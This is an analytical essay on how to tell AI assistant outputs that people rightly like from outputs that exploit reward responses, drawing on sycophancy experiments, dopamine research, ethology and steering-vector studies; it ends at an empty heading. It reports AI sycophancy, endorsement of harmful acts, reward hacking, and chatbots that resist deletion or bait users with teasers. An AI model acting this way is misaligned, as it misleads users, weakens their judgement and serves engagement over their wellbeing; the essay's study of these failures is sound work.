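# Telling legitimate appeal from exploitation of human reward responses in AI assistant outputs

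## Outputs people like and outputs that exploit them: the question

Developers train AI assistants partly on people's reactions to what the assistants write, so a successful assistant produces text that people like. People often like an output because it gives them something of value, such as a clear explanation, a fair criticism or a good joke, and this is legitimate appeal. An output exploits reward responses when it produces liking, craving, agreement or continued use through a response that no longer tracks benefit to the person. Developers and regulators need a way to tell the two apart. The candidate criteria come from fields that faced a similar problem earlier, including animal behaviour, addiction science, the philosophy of manipulation and advertising law.

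A small case shows where the difficulty lies. At 1 a.m. a user posts a short story to an assistant and asks for an opinion. The story is mediocre, with one good image, a slow middle and an ending that comes from nowhere. They talk about it for a while, and then the user says good night. Here are four ways the assistant's side of this could go:

- Reply A is accurate and kind. It picks out the good image, explains why the middle drags, and returns the good night.
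- Reply B calls the story brilliant.
- Reply C gives the same accurate assessment as A, but answers the good night with a teaser: there is something about the ending that it hasn't mentioned yet.
- Reply D is accurate too, and so lively that the user returns every night.

Most people would probably accept A and object to B, and many would object to C. D is harder to judge because its text contains nothing false and withholds nothing, yet someone who saw only the usage logs, which show the user awake after one and back the next night, could easily mistake it for C.

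### Why liking, persuasion and return visits don't settle it

Asking users which reply was best is not a reliable way to tell whether a reply exploits them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of this, from three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants. Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to flatter or agree with a user beyond what the facts support. In one experiment, 800 people each recalled a real quarrel and discussed it for eight turns with a model that either endorsed their conduct or didn't. Those who got the endorsing model were about 25% more convinced that they had been right, and about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair things. They also rated its replies as better, trusted it more, and put their likelihood of returning 13% higher.

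The experiments compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral condition (readers tended to take neutral replies as approval), so part of the gap may come from people disliking being told off. They also measured whether people said they intended to return, not whether they did. Even with these limitations, ratings went up while judgement got worse, so a high rating isn't proof that a reply did the user any good.

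Persuasion raises the same problem. Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in 2024 that dialogues with an AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, a result that Cheng and colleagues cite as evidence of how persuasive AI can be. An assistant can change someone's mind for the better, but it can also talk someone out of an apology they owe, so a change of mind alone doesn't distinguish the two cases.

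For return visits, a line of probability makes the problem exact. Seeing a user come back multiplies the odds that the reply was exploitative by the ratio

P(return | exploitation) / P(return | legitimate appeal).

If a legitimately appealing output and an exploitative one would each bring the user back on eight nights in ten, the likelihood ratio is 1, and a return visit gives no evidence of which kind the user received. Liking and return visits still give some information about ordinary failures, since people do abandon a useless assistant. They don't help in the contested cases, where people like and return to both kinds of output.

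### Reward prediction error

Outputs people like and outputs that exploit them look alike because people learn to return to both in the same way. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, trace the idea of reinforcement to Edward Thorndike, who watched cats solve puzzles by trial and error. Actions with pleasant outcomes became more frequent, and actions with unpleasant ones became rarer. Leon Kamin later found that once rats had fully learned that one cue predicts an outcome, they learned nothing about a second cue presented with it. The outcome still came, but the rats already expected it. Learning therefore seems to depend on the gap between what an animal expected and what it got.

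The standard formula for that gap, the reward prediction error, is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s).

Here s is the current situation, s′ is the next one, r is the reward received, and V is the learner's estimate of how much reward a situation leads to. The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. After each step, the learner adds a fraction α of the error δ to its estimate, so V(s) becomes V(s) + αδ. *Reward Bases*, a modelling paper on dopamine, gives both equations in this form.

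As an example with invented numbers, let s be the moment after the user has posted a story and before the reply appears. Warm praise gives a reward of r = 10, and nothing of value follows it, so V(s′) = 0. On the first night the user expects nothing, so V(s) = 0 and δ = 10. With α = 0.5, V(s) rises to 5. The same praise gives δ = 5 on the second night and 2.5 on the third. After a couple of weeks V(s) is close to 10, and the praise yields almost no signal. If the user then gets an honest, friendly assessment with a reward of 4, δ = 4 − 10 = −6. The reply registers as a loss, though it would have been a pleasant surprise on the first night.

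The signal also moves earlier. When the user sees the app's icon, no reward has arrived, so r = 0, but the next situation is now worth 10. The icon used to predict nothing, so its previous value was 0. With γ = 0.9, δ = 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9.

In 1997, Schultz, Dayan and Montague published recordings from macaque neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. Dudhabhate and Costa report that between 55 and 80% of the dopamine neurons recorded fired more at an unexpected reward or at a cue that predicted a reward. These neurons showed no particular response to a fully expected reward and fired less when an expected reward failed to come. Their firing changed much as δ does in the formula. When Steinberg and colleagues later stimulated dopamine neurons in rats during Kamin's procedure, the animals did learn about the redundant second cue, which suggests that the signal causes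 learning rather than merely accompanying it.

The theory is under some strain. Many dopamine neurons don't behave this way, dopamine also supports learning where there is no reinforcement, and Dudhabhate and Costa think that neuroscientists will either improve the framework significantly or abandon it. Not much hangs on the outcome here. What matters is that the formula contains no term for benefit: r is whatever the nervous system treats as rewarding, deserved or not. A good teacher's praise drives δ just as empty praise does, and so, presumably, does a lively conversation. "It triggers dopamine" is therefore useless as an accusation. (The formula also leaves out that the pull to repeat an experience can outlast the pleasure of it.)

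Praise counts as a reward in this sense. *A Multidimensional View on Social and Non-Social Rewards* lists smiles, praise, a thumbs-up and a good reputation among social rewards, meaning positive experiences that involve other people. According to *Seven computations of the social brain*, social rewards draw on the same dopamine systems as food and sex. It is less clear whether they work as strongly when a machine supplies them. *The role of the striatum in social behavior* reviews imaging studies in which the striatum, a region central to reward, responded less when people shared money or cooperated with a computer than with a person. But in the 1990s Clifford Nass and colleagues found that users prefer computers that flatter and praise them, as Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) recount in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*.

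The best data on social reward outside the laboratory concern social media. In *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media*, Turner, Gunschera and colleagues (2026) fitted seven models to the posting histories of 2,696 Twitter users. When a post drew more Likes than the user's recent posts had led them to expect, the user tended to post again sooner, as the formula predicts. The models that fitted best combined this reward learning with habit, and the most frequent posters relied more on habit. The study found no link between these learning patterns and users' wellbeing. This null result comes from one platform and concerns Likes rather than conversation with an assistant, but it is evidence against treating reward learning as a harm in itself.

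### Preference training and engagement

Rewards also shape the assistant. In preference training, people compare alternative replies to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers usually train a second model to predict those judgements, then adjust the assistant so that its outputs score higher. Engineers call the score a reward, but it is a number used in training, not a pleasure anyone feels. The method's weakness is that the score reflects how replies strike people when they read them. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) describes this kind of optimisation as open to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its designers didn't intend, whether the score comes from people, another AI or an automatic check. Flattery is an easy way to do this. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* treats sycophancy as one possible result of pushing helpfulness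 too far, because a reply that assumes the user is right looks more helpful. Some people comparing two replies about a story they wrote will probably prefer the more flattering one.

Engagement is measured use, such as time spent, messages sent and return visits. A company can track it without surveying users, and often has a financial reason to increase it. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) reports that companion apps, which offer a chatbot as friend or partner, encourage engagement and are developing ways to charge for it, for instance by limiting how much a user can talk. Engagement is a poor measure of benefit. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), heavier use at the start predicted heavier use later and, through it, slightly lower wellbeing (indirect effects of −0.02 to −0.03). Early use had no significant direct association with later wellbeing. These correlations are small and can't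 show that the chatbots caused the lower wellbeing, but they make it hard to treat rising use as a sign that users are benefiting.

Some developers say openly that they don't want every kind of engagement. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set out the values that the AI company Anthropic intends for its assistant, Claude. Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, and adds: "We don't return to such friends because we feel a compulsion to". This correctly bases the distinction on why people return, but it doesn't explain how to find out their reasons.

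### The judge changes too

Kirk and colleagues argue that an assistant can change a user's judgement as well as fool it, a possibility the discussion so far has left out. On their account, the usual approach to aligning an AI system with human goals is to specify what people want and then check whether the system delivers it. Both steps assume that these wants exist beforehand and stay the same while the system acts. But in a sustained relationship, the assistant's behaviour shapes what the user comes to want and how they perceive what they get. The assistant is then trained to satisfy wants that it is itself changing. They call alignment that takes this mutual influence into account socioaffective alignment.

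Kirk and colleagues describe a failure they call social reward hacking, in which an AI uses social and relational cues to shape a user's preferences and perceptions in a way that serves short-term rewards in its own objective (longer conversations, more disclosure, better ratings) over the user's long-term psychological wellbeing. Their examples include flattery and Replika companion chatbots that have tried to talk users out of deleting the app. Social reward hacking doesn't require intent, and they think it may be most worrying when neither the system nor the user intends it, because there is then no adversary to guard against.

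The invented numbers above show how this could work in the case of the story. If the user gets reply B every night for two weeks, reply A feels like a loss of 6 on the fifteenth night. If then asked to compare the two, the user will sincerely prefer B, and a developer who trains on that preference will get a model that produces more replies like B.

It is hard to say how much of this happens in practice. Kirk and colleagues present an argument rather than experimental evidence. They note that research has paid surprisingly little attention to how AI systems change preferences, and that most studies of people using computers last a single session. Cheng and colleagues' experiments also lasted a single session. They support the claim about perception, because participants often called the sycophantic model "objective" or "fair" when it had only echoed their views. They did not test whether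 weeks of flattery would make people want criticism less.

Another objection, this one in principle, is that good influences also change preferences. A good writing teacher leaves students wanting harsher comments than they did at the start of the course, and we don't consider that hacking. Kirk and colleagues concede that separating legitimate preference change from undue influence remains difficult in practice. One dilemma they describe is whether an AI should cater to what a user wants now or challenge it for the sake of later benefit. The user at 1 a.m. wants to hear something nice and, perhaps, also wants to write better stories. Asking the user that night favours the first wish, and asking after B has trained them for a fortnight favours it more. The natural solution is to ask what the user would approve after informed, calm consideration, but someone then has to work out what that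 would be.

### Who has to use the criterion

A definition of exploitation can be correct but useless to the people or program that must apply it. The assistant has to apply it during a conversation, using the information available there: the story, the request, the good night, and perhaps the time and some memory of earlier chats. It has no information about whether the user slept or whether the next story was any better. "Exploitative if it leaves the user worse off in six months" may be true, but the assistant can't use it to decide how to respond at 1 a.m.

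A trainer needs to score many replies with little effort, long before their consequences show, using a score that the model can't raise in unintended ways. The trainer's one advantage over the assistant is being able to compare A, B, C and D as answers to the same user. But if the criterion is only which one the user likes best, the score still doesn't distinguish replies people like from replies that exploit them.

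An auditor has to measure exploitation from outside, over many conversations, in a way that a second auditor could repeat. This is feasible for factual flattery. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, researchers asked a model the same question with and without a user's mistaken belief attached, and measured how much the error rate rose when the belief was there. A short story has no correct answer to check against. Cheng and colleagues had a similar problem with personal advice, so they compared models' responses with human verdicts. On posts to a Reddit forum where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the 11 models they tested sided with the poster 51% of the time. An auditor could use a panel of readers in a similar way for B, and for C could count the goodbyes that the assistant answers with a teaser. Neither measure would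 separate D from A. To do that, the auditor would have to find out how the nightly visits affect the user, which takes weeks of follow-up and the user's cooperation.

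## Signals stronger than what they stand for: supernormal stimuli and flattery

An assistant may have only the conversation to go on, so any criterion it applies would have to concern the reply itself. Research on animal behaviour suggests one. Animals often respond to a single feature of a thing, such as the red patch on a parent's bill, and an experimenter can exaggerate that feature while leaving out the rest. The result is a supernormal stimulus, an artificial signal that draws a stronger response than the natural thing the response evolved for. Unearned praise looks similar, because it has the feature people respond to in praise, often exaggerated, without the merit that praise is supposed to reflect.

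### Sticklebacks, gulls and eggs

The Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen studied which features animals respond to. In spring, a male stickleback has a red belly and defends a territory. In *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study* (1948), Tinbergen describes putting model fish into more than 20 such territories. The males attacked crude models with red undersides much more intensely than models without red, and accurate models without red had little or no effect. David Lack got a similar result with English robins, which attacked a tuft of red feathers and ignored a complete stuffed young robin whose breast was still brown.

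Tinbergen called these features sign stimuli and found that their effects add up. Male grayling butterflies chase females that are dark, close and fluttering. A gliding white paper model drew few chases, but painting it dark or making it flutter improved it equally well. More of one feature made up for the lack of another, which helps explain how an exaggerated signal can work when most of the real thing is missing.

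In the best-known example of an exaggerated signal, Tinbergen and Perdeck in 1950 offered herring gull chicks a long, thin red rod with three white bands near the tip, and the chicks pecked at it more than at a model of a parent's head. Because of that result, Hailman included an extremely long, thin bill among the test models in *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks*.

Eggs are the other famous case. The online textbook page *summary classic ethology* recounts Konrad Lorenz's finding that even a gigantic egg triggered the movement a greylag goose uses to roll a stray egg back to the nest. Tinbergen's pupil Gerard Baerends later took about 200 fake eggs, some of them glass, square or giant, to a gull colony on the island of Terschelling. According to the University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs*, the gulls cared about shape and size but hardly at all about dots or colour. Popular accounts, in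 which birds desert their own eggs for huge, bright blue ones, are therefore only partly true of gulls. Tinbergen had already found that blue, yellow, black and white eggs worked equally well on herring gulls. Red ones worked worse, because the bird would begin to sit down, then stop and peck at the egg. Exaggeration works only on some features, and it takes experiments to find out which.

The gull experiment that textbooks repeat most often also needs correcting. Tinbergen showed chicks cardboard heads with patches of different colours on a yellow bill, and the usual account is that they preferred the natural red. In his original data, they pecked more at black. He later attributed this to showing the red model more often than the others, and adjusted his figures without running the corrected experiment. Ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009) ran both versions in *Tinbergen revisited*. Red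 came first when they showed all the models equally often, but again failed to when they showed the red model more often, because the chicks lost interest in the model they saw most.

Tinbergen's guess was right, but he reported it as a result. *Taking science on faith* (2009), a blog post on the affair, overcorrected by describing the chicks as pecking at any colour rather than red. The thin red rod finding is unaffected because it comes from a separate experiment.

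In all these cases, only scientists are fooling the animals. Cuckoos come closer to the commercial case because the sender gains. A cuckoo chick in a reed warbler's nest makes begging calls that resemble those of a whole warbler brood, and its foster parents bring more food. But this doesn't work on every host. In *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care*, researchers played cuckoo calls to barn swallows, expecting them to feed their nestlings more. The swallows didn't, and the males fed their nestlings less.

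### Peak shift

Learning can also produce a preference for exaggeration. Suppose an experimenter rewards a pigeon for pecking when a 5 cm bar appears and gives it nothing for pecking at a 4 cm bar. On a model that the psychologist Kenneth Spence proposed in 1937, the bird acquires a tendency to peck, strongest at 5 cm, and a tendency to hold back, strongest at 4 cm. Both tendencies spread to bars of similar length. With invented numbers, the net pull of a bar x centimetres long might be

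pull(x) = 100·exp(−(x − 5)²/8) − 60·exp(−(x − 4)²/8).

At 5 cm, the pull is 100 − 53 = 47. At 6 cm, it is 88 − 36 = 52. The pigeon pecks more at the 6 cm bar, which it has never seen, than at the 5 cm bar that brought food, because the 6 cm bar closely resembles the rewarded bar and is much less like the unrewarded one than the 5 cm bar is. Psychologists call this peak shift. In 1959 H. M. Hanson showed it in pigeons with coloured light. After learning to peck at 550 nanometres and not at a slightly longer wavelength, the birds pecked most at around 540.

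At 8 cm, the formula gives a pull of only 32 − 8 = 24, so a gross exaggeration has less pull than the original.

A writer might similarly learn that warm comments come from readers who liked a story and lukewarm ones from readers who didn't. Spence's model predicts that this writer would respond most to a comment somewhat warmer than any sincere reader has made, and less to one that gushes. The model describes pigeons and may well be wrong about writers, but it does show that ordinary learning from honest feedback could be enough to produce a taste for exaggeration, without any special instinct.

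### The criterion

The criterion that comes out of this work is that an output exploits when it amplifies a cue while dropping the benefit the cue used to indicate. To apply it, compare an output o with a plain alternative o₀ that answers the same request. Let c be the strength of the cue and b the benefit that usually came with it. Then o is exploitative if

c(o) > c(o₀) and b(o) < b(o₀).

Both conditions matter. A dull, useless reply lowers b without raising c, so it is bad but not exploitative. A reply that raises both is better than the plain one.

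For the story posted at 1 a.m., reply A, which is honest and kind, can serve as the plain alternative. Reply B, which calls the story brilliant, meets both conditions because it contains more praise than A and tells the user less about the story. Reply C gives A's assessment, then adds a teaser suggesting there is something worth knowing about the ending. If the assistant has nothing more to say about it, C is exploitative. If it does, the case against C is weaker because the user still gets the benefit, a day late, though it's hard to see why the assistant couldn't have said it that night.

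An assistant can compare two drafts during the conversation, and a trainer can compare drafts in bulk. But someone has to specify the cue and measure the benefit separately from it, and food research shows how difficult that is.

### Food

Deirdre Barrett, a psychologist at Harvard Medical School, extended Tinbergen's idea to modern life in *Supernormal Stimuli* (2010). She argues that human instincts about food, sex and territory evolved for life on the savannah, and that modern products trigger them more strongly than anything there could. Junk food concentrates sugar, salt and fat, and television concentrates laughter, smiling faces and sudden action. But the argument is too broad, since it fits almost anything people enjoy. Researchers have tried to quantify it, at least for food.

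Food also exposes a fault in the criterion's wording. Sweetness used to indicate calories. A doughnut is very sweet and has plenty of calories, while a diet soda is sweet and has almost none. Under a literal reading of the criterion, the soda would count as exploitation and the doughnut would not. That is roughly backwards, because extra calories no longer do most eaters any good. "Benefit" therefore has to mean what is good for this person now, rather than whatever the cue originally indicated. This definition fixes the criterion, but it requires someone to judge what is good for the person.

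In 2019 Tera Fazzino and colleagues took descriptions of highly palatable food from the research literature and turned them into a definition. A food is hyper-palatable if it meets any one of three conditions, which *The Nutrition Facts of Comfort Foods in the United States* gives as follows:

| Type of food | First threshold | Second threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Meats and meals | more than 25% of calories from fat | sodium at least 0.30% of weight |
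| Desserts | more than 20% of calories from fat | more than 20% of calories from sugar |
| Breads and other starchy food | more than 40% of calories from carbohydrate | sodium at least 0.20% of weight |

A home-made cheese sandwich that contains 250 kcal, 10 g of fat and 0.5 g of sodium per 100 g is hyper-palatable. Fat supplies 9 kcal a gram, so 90 of the 250 kcal, or 36%, come from fat, and sodium makes up 0.5% of the weight.

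There is some early evidence that the definition of hyper-palatable food picks out sensible things. *Hyper-palatable foods in elementary school lunches* notes that it includes fast food and excludes raw fruit. But it also includes a great deal else. By one count in *Ultraprocessed Foods and Obesity Risk*, 62% of the items in a large US food database qualify. *Nutrients or processing?* puts the share at 46.8% in a British dietary survey, and about four-fifths of those qualifying items were ultra-processed, which roughly means manufactured from industrial ingredients. *Examination of hyper-palatable foods and their nutrient characteristics using globally crowdsourced data* (Jun, Knowles and Fazzino, 2025) covered 314,229 items from 17 countries and found that the qualifying foods exceeded the thresholds by 70 to 229%. Many of the foods the definition is meant to identify are therefore well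 above its thresholds, and measuring how far a food exceeds them would probably be more informative than a yes or no.

More importantly for the criterion, the thresholds measure only the cue, not protein, vitamins or the food's effects on the person who eats it. Measuring those effects requires feeding people the food and weighing them.

In a trial that Kevin Hall and colleagues published in 2019, twenty adults with stable weight lived in a hospital research ward of the US National Institutes of Health for 28 days. They spent two weeks on an ultra-processed diet and two on an unprocessed one, in random order. At each of three daily meals, they could eat as much as they wanted for up to an hour. The researchers matched the diets they offered for total calories, energy density, fibre, sugars, sodium and the balance of fat, carbohydrate and protein, as *Time to revisit the passive overconsumption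 hypothesis?* describes. People ate an average of 508 kcal a day more on the ultra-processed diet, nearly all of it carbohydrate and fat. They gained 0.9 kg in those two weeks and lost 0.9 kg on the unprocessed diet, according to the review *Ultra-processed foods consumption and health-related outcomes*.

The participants rated the two diets equally pleasant, which weakens what at first looks like the criterion's best evidence in humans. If exaggerated taste had made them overeat, they would probably have noticed the taste. *Ultra-Processing or Oral Processing?* treats the equal ratings as a failure to confirm the hyper-palatability account, and points instead to energy density and eating rate. (The diets were matched for energy density with drinks included, so the solid food could still have differed.) *Are ultra-processed foods too tasty?* objects that the concept is circular, because researchers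 define hyper-palatable foods by nutrient combinations linked to overeating and then use hyper-palatability to explain the overeating. It also asks why home cooking with the same nutrients, such as the cheese sandwich, wouldn't have the same effect.

The charge of circularity seems fair. Hall's result still holds, since people did eat more and gain weight, but the charge weakens the reading of that result as a supernormal stimulus. If people overate because the food went down quickly, then the manufacturers had removed something that slows eating more than they had amplified a signal. Something similar could be true of D, the accurate and lively reply that brings the user back every night. D has more of the cue than A and no less of the benefit, so it passes the criterion, but comparing cue with benefit would miss any harm that comes from how easy it is to continue.

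A later trial offers some evidence on whether the exaggerated form or the missing benefit causes the harm. In *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines*, 55 overweight or obese adults in England ate as much as they wanted for eight weeks on each of two diets, both of which followed the national dietary guidelines. They lost 2.06% of their body weight on minimally processed food and 1.05% on ultra-processed food. Processing still made a difference, but ultra-processed food that met the guidelines did not cause weight gain. This trial differed from Hall's in too many ways for a direct comparison, and *Ultra-processed foods and cardiometabolic risk* warns that feeding trials in general are small and last eight weeks at most. The result tentatively suggests that much of the harm depends on what the food lacks.

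### Praise that doesn't track merit

Praise is useful when it depends on how good the work is. Suppose a friend praises nine in ten good stories and three in ten bad ones. If a writer thinks a story is equally likely to be good or bad, the friend's praise should triple the odds that it is good (0.9/0.3 = 3), raising the probability from 50% to 75%. Praise from someone who praises everything would leave it at 50%, however warm the praise is.

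Cheng and colleagues measured how freely 11 AI models give a related kind of approval, the endorsement of something the user has done or plans to do. Another model sorted the replies, and the endorsement rate was

replies that affirm / (replies that affirm + replies that don't).

The calculation excluded replies that took no explicit side, which left the median model with 885 of 3,027 general requests for advice. Overall, models affirmed users 49% more often than humans did, compared with 50% in the 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues. The 49% figure appears to be a gap in percentage points. On general advice, the human rate was 39%, and the chart shows the models averaging 48 points higher, which would put them at about 87%.

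The models also approved of harmful or dishonest acts. Given 6,560 statements describing such acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a piece of work, they affirmed 47% of those on which they took a side. The Decoder describes a milder case, in which someone asked whether it was wrong to leave rubbish hanging from a tree in a park that had no bins. The top human answer explained that you take your rubbish home when there are no bins, whereas OpenAI's GPT-4o called the user's intention to clean up "commendable".

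The models' 51% rate of siding with forum posters whom the community had judged to be in the wrong gives a rough idea of what such an endorsement is worth. Even if they also sided with every poster who was in the right, their endorsement would multiply the odds of being right by at most 1/0.51, or about 2. A user who started at even odds should move to 66% and no further. So the approval carries some information, though much less than it seems to, and the criterion has to allow for degrees. (All this takes the verdicts of Reddit voters as the truth, which is a convenience.)

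People don't discount the approval nearly enough. Besides the live chats about participants' own quarrels, Cheng and colleagues ran two experiments using written scenarios, with 804 and 801 participants. Each participant imagined being the poster in one of four disputes where the forum had found against the poster, then read a reply that sided with either the poster or the forum. Those who read a reply siding with the poster rated themselves 62% more in the right in one experiment and 43% more in the other, and were 28% and 21% less willing to repair things. In letters to the other person, 50% of this group apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest.

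These scenarios are less lifelike than the live chats, but they fit the criterion better. In the live chats, one version of the model had instructions to treat whatever the user had done as justified, and the other to treat it as unacceptable. Nobody knew who had been right, and presumably some of the people who got endorsement deserved it. In the scenarios, the endorsement always contradicted the human verdict. An exploratory analysis also suggests that the endorsing replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, even though people ask for advice largely to get an outside view.

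One of the scenario experiments separated warmth from endorsement. Half of the participants got replies in a friendly, human-sounding tone and half got the same content in a neutral one. The tone made no significant difference to how right people felt or whether they wanted to make amends. This is good news for reply A, since it suggests that an assistant can be kind about a story without doing the damage that a false verdict does. (Developers may find the two hard to keep apart in practice, because training a model to be warm can also make it more sycophantic.)

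In the other experiment, some participants were told that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Participants trusted the supposed human more and rated the reply higher, but the label did not significantly change how much the endorsement swayed them. Telling users they are talking to a machine is therefore unlikely to help much.

Across the three experiments, participants rated the endorsing replies about 9 to 15% higher in quality than the other replies, but each participant saw only one kind. The experiments therefore don't show that people would choose a flattering reply over an honest one if they saw both, though many probably would.

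### Music, novels and good teaching

Exaggeration alone doesn't make something exploitative, since much of what people value is exaggerated. Costa and Corazza (2006) compared 776 painted portraits with photographs of people of the same sex and age, and found larger, rounder eyes and fuller lips in the paintings. The anthropologist Pascal Boyer has suggested that music is a superstimulus for an ear tuned to speech. A novel puts more danger and confession into a week than most people experience in ten years. A good teacher draws a diagram that leaves out nearly all the detail, and acts astonished by a result they have already taught many times.

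The usual reply is that exaggeration is harmless when people still get the benefit. This holds up well for the teacher, whose simplified diagram and show of surprise direct attention to what matters. Anyone can check the benefit by giving the students a problem to solve. The same applies to an assistant that explains compound interest with a ridiculous example about a sandwich.

Music is harder to judge by this criterion. If Boyer is right, music exaggerates the sound of someone speaking. That sound used to indicate that somebody had something to tell you, which is mostly not the case in music. Taken literally, the criterion would therefore class a string quartet as exploitative. Counting pleasure as a benefit would clear music, but it would also clear flattery, because people enjoy being flattered.

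A better answer looks at what the person takes the cue to mean. Concertgoers don't take the sound of a cello as information about their lives, but a user who asks for an opinion and gets "brilliant" believes they have received one. The user responds to what praise usually means, which in this case is false. Consistent with this, Cheng and colleagues found that participants who saw the adviser as more objective shifted further under its endorsement. They measured that perception but didn't vary it, so perhaps participants who agreed with the verdict simply found the adviser more objective. Still, this version gives sensible answers in cases where the plain one struggles. For example, a user who asks for a pep talk before an exam, and knows it's a pep talk, isn't getting a false assessment.

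It also suggests that we can test whether the praise is about the story by substituting a worse story and seeing whether the praise changes.

This answer makes the criterion work well for flattery but poorly for doughnuts. People who eat a doughnut know what it is, so mistaking it for something else can't explain what is wrong with selling them a sixth one.

### From gulls to conversation

The animal experiments show that an animal can respond most strongly to something that does it no good, so a strong preference is not proof of a benefit. They don't show that any particular human preference has gone wrong, and the barn swallows show that an exaggerated signal can also fail.

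Most of the rest of the comparison is metaphor. Tinbergen himself restricted sign stimuli to innate behaviour and thought learned responses depend on much more complicated situations. He cites a study in which a male cichlid fish reared in isolation would court a silvery ball. Males reared among their own species had learned from experience and never courted any model, however accurate.

People have decades of experience with praise, and they learn to discount it when it comes from grandmothers or salesmen. Yet on average, Cheng's participants didn't discount the praise of a machine that takes everybody's side, although the cichlid results might have suggested that adults would. Because that finding comes from people, it doesn't depend on the experiments with gulls and red sticks.

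The herring gull chicks in Leiden lost interest in the model they saw most often. The flattery experiments don't show whether somebody who hears every night that their stories are brilliant would similarly start to discount the praise or would go on believing it, because each of Cheng's participants had only one reply or one conversation.

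## Wanting more while liking less

A user may come to enjoy an assistant's nightly flattery less without coming back for it less often. Liking is the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting is the pull to seek or repeat it. The psychologists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge have argued since 1993 that separate brain processes produce the two, and that in addiction wanting grows out of proportion to liking. Their work suggests distinguishing legitimate appeal from exploitation by how a user's responses change over weeks of use.

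### The evidence for two processes

In the 1980s, most neuroscientists believed that dopamine produced pleasure. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes experiments that contradicted this. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, so researchers can judge how much a rat likes a taste without making it work for a reward. Rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in the striatum never ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord, but they still licked their lips as usual when a sweet solution was put in their mouths. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue and eat more food, but didn't increase their signs of enjoying it.

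In people too, suppressing dopamine reduces how much they want rewards but not how much they like them. Patients with Parkinson's disease, whose brains are short of dopamine, give milkshakes normal ratings even when they are apathetic about rewards in general. Some Parkinson's drugs stimulate dopamine receptors directly, and up to 45% of patients who take them may develop strong new urges, which sometimes become compulsive gambling, shopping or binge eating. Some patients also take far more L-dopa, another Parkinson's drug, than their doctors prescribe. They want it more than other patients do but don't necessarily like it more.

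Robinson and Berridge attribute the growth of wanting to sensitisation, an increase in a drug's effect with repeated use. In vulnerable people and animals, repeated, spaced doses make the dopamine system react more strongly to the drug and its cues, and this change can last for years. If dopamine drives wanting but not liking, wanting will grow whether or not liking does. The extra wanting comes in bursts, mostly when the person meets a cue in a setting where the drug is available. Flight attendants who smoke, for example, typically crave a cigarette only near the end of a long flight. On this account, the app icon that came to predict praise in the earlier example could also trigger these bursts of wanting.

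Wanting can increase without liking falling. In a ten-year study of people who abused alcohol, those who developed alcohol use disorder wanted alcohol more as the years passed, while their liking for it stayed high. Robinson and Berridge say they are partly responsible for the belief that liking has to fall, because a figure in their 1993 paper showed it declining.

They devised the theory to explain drug addiction, and even among people who try drugs it applies to a vulnerable minority (25–40% of people who try heroin become addicted). They now think that some people can become sensitised to gambling, food or sex without taking any drug. Applying the theory to conversation with an assistant would extend it further.

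### The criterion

On this criterion, an output exploits if, over repeated exposure, wanting rises while liking falls or stays flat. If w is the average change in a person's wanting from one session to the next, and l is the average change in liking, the condition is

w > 0 and l ≤ 0.

Reply D, the accurate and lively one, shows the problem with "stays flat". If the user enjoys the conversation equally every night but looks forward to it a little more each day, wanting has risen and liking hasn't, so D counts as exploitation. A weekly choir practice would count too if a singer looked forward to it more each week but enjoyed it the same amount. Requiring liking to fall would rule out both as exploitation, but it would also rule out alcohol for the drinkers who liked it as much as ever.

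Conversely, the criterion can miss the problem with Reply B, the flattering one. If the user never tires of hearing that the stories are brilliant, liking and wanting may rise together. A gap between the two is therefore at most a warning sign, and someone still has to check whether the user benefits.

### Setting the dose

The most thorough test of this criterion on AI is *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers varied the strength of a model's relationship-seeking behaviour, which included humour, claimed feelings, self-disclosure and signs of personal investment, and followed its users for a month.

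They set its strength with a technique called steering. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and at each layer it represents every piece of text as a long list of numbers, its activations. A steering vector is another list of the same length. If a is the activations at one layer and v is the vector, the steered model carries on from

a + λv.

The multiplier λ sets how strongly the model seeks a relationship with the user. At λ = 0 the model behaves as usual, at λ = 1 it seeks a relationship much more than usual, and at λ = −1 it is cold and formal.

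To find v, the researchers had language models write thousands of pairs of replies, in which one reply sought a bond and the other avoided it. Training adjusted only the vector, so as to increase

log[P(seeking | a + v) / P(seeking | a)] − log[P(avoiding | a + v) / P(avoiding | a)],

where P is the probability that the model would write that reply. The first term grows as the vector makes the bond-seeking reply more likely, and subtracting the second favours vectors that make the other reply less likely. Training also favoured the reverse result for −v, which is why one vector can make the model either warmer or colder. The researchers trained 32 vectors and chose one that acts on layer 31 of Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model from Meta.

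Users can override a written instruction to be friendly more easily than they can override steering. When simulated users asked for a different style halfway through a conversation, models following written instructions shifted by about 4 points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered model shifted by less than 0.25. In a preliminary study, 297 people rated the steered model as more relationship-seeking as λ increased, but did not find it less coherent.

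Raising λ made the model more sycophantic as well as warmer. Its score on sycophancy tests rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5. The trials used only the range from −1 to 1, but some of the effects that Kirk and colleagues attribute to relationship-seeking could still come from flattery.

### Four weeks of conversation
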